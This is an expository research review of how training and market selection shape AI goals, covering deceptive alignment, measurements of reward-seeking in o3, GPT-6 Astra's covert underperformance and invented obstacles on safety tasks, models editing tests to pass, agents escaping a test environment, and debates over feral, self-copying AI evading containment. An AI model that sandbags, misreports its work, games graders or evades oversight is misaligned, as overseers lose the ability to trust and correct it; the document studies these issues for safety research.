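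The planner is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. They say it requires a program to care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training selects it by some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Such a program would have a reason to behave well in training so that its own objective survived.

There is some early evidence of the understanding this requires. In *Misaligned!*, thezvi quotes the evaluation company Apollo Research on GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. In one or two of every thousand runs, the model reasoned without prompting about how training on its current actions could change its later behaviour. Apollo regards such reasoning as a precursor to deception in training.

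### Whether evolution is a good guide to trained AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) use human evolution to argue that an AI system's preferences will be related to its training target in complicated ways that nobody can predict, because developers grow the system by training it and don't write its goals. Selection for fitness left people with a taste for sugar, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to also find options that didn't exist in training, and to use them to satisfy its preferences in ways its developers never wanted.

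Pope (2023) argues against a related argument about abilities in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in what an AI can do, in which its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect it point out that evolution produced humans' ability to learn, and that humans then gained abilities through learning far faster than evolution could add them.

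Pope attributes the human jump to a bottleneck in evolution. In the passage quoted in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, each generation of animals learns over billions of steps, then dies and loses everything it learned, while selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits. Culture let humans keep what earlier generations had learned. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because what the network learns stays in its parameters from one update to the next.

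*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that this account misleads readers about evolutionary history. Other animals do pass on some learned behaviour, such as birdsong. Knowing the cause of one jump also doesn't rule out jumps with other causes. But Pope's argument concerns only how fast abilities grow, so someone could accept all of it and still expect training to produce unintended goals, as evolution did. Whether training does so depends on other ways it differs from evolution.

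One difference between evolution and gradient descent is that evolution selects genomes, which then build learners. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes can specify only a general layout, some rules for learning and some basic drives. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters directly, which gives it much finer control. This difference also weakens the contraception example. Modern people are new learners who grew up with contraceptives, not ancestral humans moved to a new environment, so their position differs from that of an AI that meets a new situation after training. However, gradient descent still controls only behaviour on the training examples, and the coin-collecting agent was also trained directly.

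Evolution and training also differ in which goals were available to select. Biologists worked out the modern concept of genetic fitness in the twentieth century, so none of our distant ancestors could have had it as a goal, and selection can't favour a desire that nobody has. A language model has learned about honesty and helpfulness from text before reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen goals already close to the intended ones. But the same text describes graders and rewards, which makes the score-seeker's goal available too.

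Designers can also inspect what they have trained and correct it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its tests had missed, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

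Deliberate training can change behaviour quite broadly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness into the usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in fields this training had not covered.

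Correction can also fail in unexpected ways. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a model picks up from another model's answers, such as a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not. Designers can try to correct an unwanted goal, which evolution could not, but they succeed only if they can detect the goal and find a change that removes it.

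### Measuring what a model seeks

Højmark and colleagues developed a way to detect score-seeking in trained models. They changed a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

To give the model a belief about what the grader prefers, Højmark and colleagues trained it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents written as if the belief were true. The documents described only what graders or people prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may recognise a test and give the response the tester seems to want.

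In one case, a copy of the model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. If the first copy used comprehensions in 90 per cent of its answers and the second in 20 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 70 percentage points.

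To check the method on models with known aims, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three other sets of tasks, it was wrong about the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law that served as a control. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models had not simply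 become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

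| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences between the copies are more informative than the rates themselves. Both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often after reading the documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

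Training that rewarded cheating also made two models more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks, which they learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Such a disposition may be limited to situations that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study by Richard Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks Anthropic could find. The model cheated on many kinds of graded tasks but refused harmful requests as reliably as the ordinary version. It complied with harmful requests only when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

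The o3 finding comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The result could mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. It could also mean that the invented documents didn't work on Olmo, which is why Højmark and colleagues say a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Their method also can't separate a score-seeker from a planner, because both follow the grader as long as its judgement matters to them.

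### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward, as breeding for one trait shifts others. Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it reads:

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to the reinforcement learning of language models. In its small simulation, the reward function stayed the same while the correlation between a trait and reward varied. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

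Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader. Attempts of every kind succeed 80 per cent of the time, except that reasoning about the grader always works on the 5 per cent of tasks that have a flaw. Attempts that use it therefore succeed 81 per cent of the time overall. If training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, their share rises only from 1 to 1.012 per cent in the first round, but it passes half after about 370 rounds. If the share started at zero, it would stay there, because selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. Real training wouldn't follow this calculation exactly, since reinforcing one answer also changes how the model responds to other tasks.

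Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team verified it on different models and training methods. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

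A simplified example with 20 rounds of training shows why. Each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds. A habit suited to one environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of reasoning about the grader. If all 20 rounds take place in that environment, both strategies double every time and the habit keeps its lead. If each round instead takes place in a different environment that needs a different habit, each habit doubles once, while reasoning about the grader doubles 20 times and ends with about 500 times the weight of any habit. *Physics of RL* found the same tendency in an earlier mathematical model, where enough extra variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out rarer.

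Varied training would have corrected the coin-collecting agent, but it may favour score-seekers. It could also favour task-seekers, because sincerely trying to do the task works in many environments too. Which gains more depends on how often the tests are wrong and how common each kind of reasoning was at the start.

### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a disposition that doesn't look like score-seeking. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed that when the model worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, one project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

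OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, adds that Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, from close to zero early on to 6 percentage points.

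OpenAI then left out more and more of the attempts to see what explained the gap:

| Attempts left out | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to hide withheld help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts in which the model neither refused nor wrote down a decision to hold back. Excluding the attempts in which the model expressed doubt nearly eliminated the gap, but this doesn't establish that doubt caused it, because tasks that prompt doubt may also be harder in other ways.

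Nobody had asked for this behaviour, and OpenAI could not determine where it came from. In some tests, one of the graders used in reinforcement learning scored covertly reduced help higher than refusal or full help. Training on one set of examples also made a model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. Subtracting that training's effect from Astra's parameters removed the gap, but developers don't normally alter models this way, and the examples alone did not account for the behaviour.

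The motive is also uncertain. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as a strategy, and regards excessive caution as the simplest explanation. The gap grew by half when the model was told to be careful. Some safety research involves training models to evade monitors or break into systems, which resembles work that models learn to avoid in safety training. In the discussion that thezvi quotes, an OpenAI employee suggested that the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to get around safeguards. Neel Nanda answered that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. The employee agreed that the behaviour was misaligned, but did not think the motive seemed very malicious.

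## Selection among AI systems when no designer sets the criterion

The AI industry as a whole has no equivalent of a breeder or benchmark author who decides what counts as success. Companies release systems, customers keep some and abandon others, and developers build on the ones that do well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that natural selection could come to dominate this process and would produce AI systems that act against human interests.

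### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread further than others. These are Lewontin's conditions, so selection will act on AI systems.
2. Competition makes the selection strong and weakens human influence over it. A company or an army that checks every decision will lose to one that lets its AI act alone, so people hand over more and more decisions.
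3. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish ones, but those will lose to their rivals.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread its own information, often to the detriment of others. Such behaviour needs no bad intention. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene for sparing all cubs would not last long. An AI system that takes over someone's job can count as selfish in this sense. This broad definition makes step 3 easier to accept but weakens the conclusion, since accounting software that replaced bookkeepers would also count as selfish.

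Hendrycks also describes how more dangerous traits could spread. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will sometimes do better. An agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that stands alone, so it is more likely to last. Where users can't judge the work, an agent that only appears useful may spread as easily as one that is useful.

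Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection favors AIs over humans, doesn't regard that outcome as certain, because worldwide coordination could reduce the competition that drives it. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that the case relied on verbal arguments and asked for a formal model of the kind common in biology and economics. Such a model would have to specify how often deception benefits an agent and what happens to agents that people catch, because these factors determine whether honest agents spread faster than deceptive ones.

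### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In step 1 of his argument, the term covers any process that meets the conditions, including dog breeding. Step 3, they argue, is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks set this distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

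They use a framework of Godfrey-Smith's called Darwinian spaces. Instead of asking whether a population evolves by natural selection, it places the population along several dimensions, from textbook cases to marginal ones. On most of them, AI development is far from the textbook case:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
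| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Engineers who partly understand the effects |
| Selection | Blind | By developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if all the variation were random, a breeder who chose the tamest animals would still get tame animals.

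They call this kind of selection domestication, and their test is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI systems meet it, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of which ones it copies.

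Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that an AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. For natural selection to be the cause, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

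In Avida, programs evolved to hide their copying speed from Charles Ofria's test, even though they had no selfish aim to conceal. Ofria had less control over their reproduction than a developer has over a language model's, because Avida's programs copy themselves.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive for self-preservation and dominance, and would resist attempts to switch them off. They call this "going feral", by analogy with escaped farm animals. They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead. The selection would then not be blind, but people would have lost control of it in either case.

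### Breeding foxes for tameness

The best-known attempt to domesticate an animal from scratch began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his team at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk started breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. His colleague Trut (1999) explains in *Early Canid Domestication* that Belyaev believed tameness, more than any other quality, determined how well an animal could adapt to life with people. The team first removed the fearful and aggressive foxes, then bred from the friendliest. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they watched how each fox reacted to a gloved hand and kept the tamest 10 per cent or so of each generation.

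By the sixth generation, 2 per cent of the foxes belonged to an "elite" class that eagerly approached people. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* gives a later figure of about 70 per cent. Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward* reports that Trut eventually bred aggressive foxes too, as a comparison group. Whether the foxes became tame or aggressive depended on which trait the breeders selected for, so strict selection doesn't have to produce aggression, which supports Boudry and Friederich.

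Farmers had already bred the foxes in captivity for about 50 years before the experiment began. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* infers from the rapid change in the first ten generations that the founders already carried genes for tameness. Selection made those genes more common, so tameness could increase without new mutations.

The tame foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, which the team hadn't selected for. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020) traces the animals to eastern Canada and argues that researchers have overstated how often such traits accompany domestication. This criticism doesn't undermine the finding that the foxes became tamer. A more relevant side effect, mentioned in the AI forum post *Are AIs like animals?*, is that breeding for friendliness also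 improved the foxes' cognitive abilities.

The comparison between breeding foxes and selecting AI systems is weakest in how candidates are tested. A fox doesn't know that its reaction to a hand decides whether it will breed, so its behaviour is good evidence of its temperament. A capable language model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which would make the result weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

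### What competition has selected so far

Domestication protects people only if those doing the selecting want safe systems and can recognise them. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Neglecting safety can cost an airline a lot of money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

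Hendrycks sees the opposite trend in AI, with developers giving up some understanding at each stage in return for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand. Large language models then had abilities that their developers discovered only after release.

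Both records fit a market that rewards the kinds of safety buyers can see. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but a customer can't see what a language model would do in a situation that hasn't come up. Boudry and Friederich accept that this opacity makes AI harder to control than aircraft or reactors. They note that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding heredity, and sometimes produced bad crops, such as new varieties of potato that turned out to be poisonous.

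Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows that being hard to remove doesn't guarantee survival. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. People still stopped using it as it became slow, insecure and incompatible with newer sites, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

Deployed AI systems provide some evidence too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. People who tried the update before general release liked it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. Users' attachment to a model can also affect how long it stays available. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that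 the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026.

User approval therefore favoured flattery for a time, and users' attachment to one model kept it in use for about six more months. But OpenAI made the decision in each case, and it reversed the flattering update once the problem became obvious. This is domestication by Boudry and Friederich's definition, even though OpenAI, as the breeder, sometimes chooses badly.

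In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reports Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Those scores show that developers select for good behaviour under test, but they are weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

None of these cases tests step 4 of Hendrycks's argument. The Price equation indicates that a test would have to measure a trait such as deceptiveness or resistance to replacement in many systems, and check whether the systems with more of it spread further and passed it on to their successors. Sales figures alone wouldn't be enough, since customers may keep a model because it is reliable, or out of habit or affection.

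### Cognitive ability and containment

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) raises the same concern as Hendrycks but doesn't treat today's market as blind evolution. Its breeder scenario corresponds to domestication and its ecosystem scenario to going feral. In the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism and manipulation to evolve even in very simple systems, as parasites did in Tierra.

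*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives a reason to doubt that breeding AI would stay under human control. Farmers have selected animals for traits that don't affect the farmers' control over breeding. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people control other animals largely because people are more intelligent. Each improvement in AI therefore reduces the advantage that makes control possible.

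Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is a good answer to the claim that ability brings a desire to escape, but a weaker one to Müller and colleagues, because a chess program has no information about its operators or the computer it runs on. An agent that writes software and manages accounts needs information about both, and that information would also help it get around restrictions.

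A system does not need to be more intelligent than people to harm them. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it has evolved to change the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller and colleagues therefore think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human abilities, especially since it would need some of the same resources as people.

Attempts to contain such systems could make them harder to contain, much as widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Suppose that a million copies of a program are spreading and one of them is good at hiding. In each round, defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide, and each survivor leaves ten copies. After four rounds, an average of 100 ordinary copies and about 600 that hide will remain. After nine rounds, there will be nearly two million copies, almost all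 of them good at hiding. Without the defenders, hiding would have given no advantage, and copies that hide would have remained one in a million.

Müller and colleagues conclude that any control short of perfect will select for evasion. The example suggests that control can still work if it starts early enough. If the defenders had started when there were only a thousand copies, probably none would have been able to hide, and four rounds would probably have removed them all. People have eradicated smallpox, though Boudry notes that it is the only human infectious disease for which they have done so.

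AI could also evolve faster than living things because it doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. Open Forum compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model could work out which ability it lacks, find the code online and add it to itself. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues also acknowledge that experiments in open-ended self-improvement remain in closed test environments and that people still maintain the machines.

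### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry answered in a letter to the same journal, a condensed version of his earlier essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. One disagreement is about who does the selecting. Müller and colleagues had argued that anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, so thousands of hobbyists, companies and criminals shape what spreads. They thought this looked more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without any central plan, and they produced different breeds because they wanted different things. He argues that varied preferences should also make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same dangerous direction.

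This works for traits people disagree about. But if nearly all users prefer an agent that finishes the job without asking permission, that preference will affect every lineage, even if the users differ widely in other ways.

Müller and colleagues also warned that later selection could undo a developer's work. A company may select for obedience, while the platforms that use its model select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, and attributes the harm to people's intentions rather than to blind evolution. His view may settle who is responsible, but it doesn't make the systems safer. It also leaves out what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. Users who keep whichever chatbot they enjoy most could similarly make a trait common without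 anyone choosing it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers set the benchmarks that largely determined which agents had offspring. Boudry therefore has a better case on this system than Müller and colleagues, who had described it as moving towards open evolution.

Boudry expects feral AI systems to appear eventually, by accident or through malice, but doubts that they would be catastrophic. He considers computer viruses the closest existing comparison. Some alter their own code to escape detection, yet decades of competition between attackers and defenders haven't ended in disaster. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have obedient AI systems to help hunt the feral ones.

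Computer viruses offer limited reassurance about feral AI because their history can't show what happens when such programs really evolve. *The Selfish Machine?* lists most of them as a marginal case of evolution because they copy themselves without heritable variation. Boudry also admits that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he thinks that case is different because the animals were much less intelligent than their hunters, whereas feral AI would face capable, domesticated AI.

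Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that as AI systems become more complex, breeders will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, ten thousand tests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing this, but the model would fail about a hundred times a day if it handled ten million tasks a day.

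In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is a risk, but points out that until genetic engineering, all breeders judged animals by their appearance and behaviour. However, a mistake in selecting an AI model can harm more people than a mistake in breeding a dog, because every copy of the model has the same fault, while a dangerous dog can attack only the people near it.

The reply also argues that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce with variation. It cites demonstrations in which AI systems copied themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues don't attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

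Boudry answers that current models only appear to deceive, because they imitate people who deceive. In biology, deception serves the interests of whatever is reproducing, but he argues that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future spread. This fits badly with his earlier essay, where he said that deception harms a model's prospects because companies retrain models that show it. If companies correct the deception they notice, a model's future depends partly on whether they notice it.

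A commenter on Boudry's essay describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sees it as a form of self-preservation. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident is evidence that agents can escape supervision without having been selected for spreading, but it isn't an example of feral evolution.

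The two sides also disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that delay can also do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But the Rio wording already requires measures to be cost-effective, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how near the danger is.

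The same issue underlies their argument over the original article's question of whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry pointed out that the coronavirus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have always controlled AI reproduction. Müller and colleagues say they meant that the routes by which such diseases emerge were known beforehand, and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes.

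### Thresholds for regulators

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for a regulator to apply. They propose assessing each AI deployment for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
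- Something selects among the versions, such as a benchmark, engagement or evasion.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud computing.

Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. An assessment of only the underlying model could miss such changes. They would therefore require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, memories and other parts came from.

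The five properties can show that a process is evolutionary, but not who controls it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the middle three, although people set its criterion. Rana and Singh's proposed conditions for release address control more directly. Agents could not obtain cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would have to be able to revoke every variant, and they would have to test beforehand that they can shut it down. But none of these conditions measures how evolvable an agent is, and Rana and Singh don't specify how much persistence or variation would make an agent evolvable enough to need them.

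## Which goals survive in mathematical models of selection

Hendrycks's argument lacked a formal model of selection. Such models exist, but they were developed mostly with animals, people and firms in mind. The simplest model tracks how common each type becomes when some types leave more copies than others.

### The replicator equation

In each generation, a type's share of the population changes in proportion to its relative fitness:

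new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

If changes happen continuously instead of in generations, this becomes the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate of the population. Types that grow faster than average become more common, and slower ones become rarer.

Suppose half of a population has a goal that costs its holders 1 per cent of their fitness. For every 100 copies that the others leave, the holders leave 99, so the ratio of holders to others shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each generation. It reaches one in a million after ln(1,000,000) ÷ −ln(0.99), or about 1,375, generations. Other costs give very different times:

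| Cost per generation | Generations from parity to one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 |
| 1% | 1,375 |
| 10% | 131 |
| 50% | 20 |

At 25 years per generation, 1,375 human generations take about 34,000 years. If a developer replaced programs every day, 1,375 generations would take less than four years.

Mutation can keep a goal in the population indefinitely even if the goal reduces fitness. If a fraction u of the copies made by agents without the goal acquire it by mutation, and the goal reduces fitness by a fraction s, its share of the population settles at u/s, where gains from mutation equal losses from selection. For example, if one copy in 10,000 acquires the goal and the goal reduces fitness by 1 per cent, its share settles at 1 per cent. With the same reduction in fitness, its share can fall to one in a million only if no more than one copy in 100 million acquires it. If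 u is greater than s and no mutation turns the goal back into another, the goal takes over the population even though it reduces fitness.

In small populations, luck can outweigh a small reproductive disadvantage. A goal that starts in half the population and has a disadvantage s eventually takes over all N agents with a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(Ns)). For a disadvantage of 1 per cent, this probability is 48 per cent among 10 agents, 27 per cent among 100, and about one in 22,000 among 1,000.

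Whether a goal that reduces fitness can survive therefore depends on how much it reduces fitness, how long selection lasts, how often the goal reappears and how many agents compete.

Mutation, extinction and population size work differently in software. An exact copy of a program has no mutations, but retraining can change a goal in many copies at once. A developer can also restore an old version from an archive, so extinction need not be permanent. Millions of copies of a language model may run at the same time, but if they are identical, the relevant population may be closer to the number of separately trained models, which is small enough for chance to affect which goals survive.

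### Whether others can see what an agent wants

The replicator equation takes as given how much a goal lowers fitness. Economists calculate this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which models agents who act on their goals but are selected only for their material success.

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Each of two agents cooperates or defects, and the table shows the first agent's payoff, which determines its fitness.

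| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

An agent that wants only its own payoff defects, because defecting earns more whatever the other agent does. If everyone defects, everyone earns 3, and a rare newcomer that likes cooperating with everybody earns only 2 and dies out.

If agents can see each other's preferences, a newcomer can cooperate only with its own kind, a strategy economists call the secret handshake. Defectors always earn 3. A newcomer also earns 3 when it meets a defector, but it earns 5 when it meets another newcomer. If agents meet at random and newcomers make up a share ε of the population, newcomers average 3 + 2ε and spread.

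*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) analysed two-person games in general. When agents can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this game means mutual cooperation. When they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs, where neither agent could earn more by changing its own action. In this game, that is mutual defection. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) similarly found that, when preferences are unobservable, a population of agents that care only about their own payoffs resists small invasions by other types in essentially any standard setting, provided that agents interact in many separate groups.

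Dekel and colleagues also found that even a very small chance of seeing the other's preferences can upset a strict equilibrium, in which any agent would do worse by changing its action. In the example, newcomers that recognise each other only one time in a hundred still have an advantage, though a hundred times smaller. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that every strict equilibrium is stable if the signal about the other's preferences is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it.

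The example suggests why. If newcomers mistake one defector in a hundred for one of their own, they lose an average of 0.01 per meeting with a defector. They then spread only if they already make up at least about half a per cent of the population.

Programs could in principle inspect each other's code, which would make the handshake easier than it is for people. But inspection helps cooperation only if it reveals what the agent will do. A program can display one set of code and run another, and such an impostor would earn 7 from every cooperator it fooled. Reading a goal from a neural network's parameters is also much harder than reading ordinary code.

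### Why a distorted goal can pay

Visible preferences can also favour goals that look like plain mistakes. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, give an example that fits two competing firms. Let each firm choose its output and earn

profit = (100 − own output − 0.5 × rival's output) × own output

An overconfident firm acts as if the 100 were about 105.3. It produces more than an accurate firm would, and a rival that knows this produces less to keep prices up. The profits are:

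| Pair | Each overconfident firm earns | Each accurate firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | – | 1,600 |
| One of each | 1,607 | 1,544 |
| Both overconfident | 1,551 | – |

Firms with a certain degree of overconfidence earn slightly more than accurate firms, whether most of the population is accurate or overconfident. Heifetz and colleagues prove that selection takes the population to exactly this degree of overconfidence, although everyone then earns less than if all had stayed accurate. Firms that are even more overconfident also die out. If each firm's output helped the other instead of hurting it, overconfidence would still spread, but both firms would end up better off.

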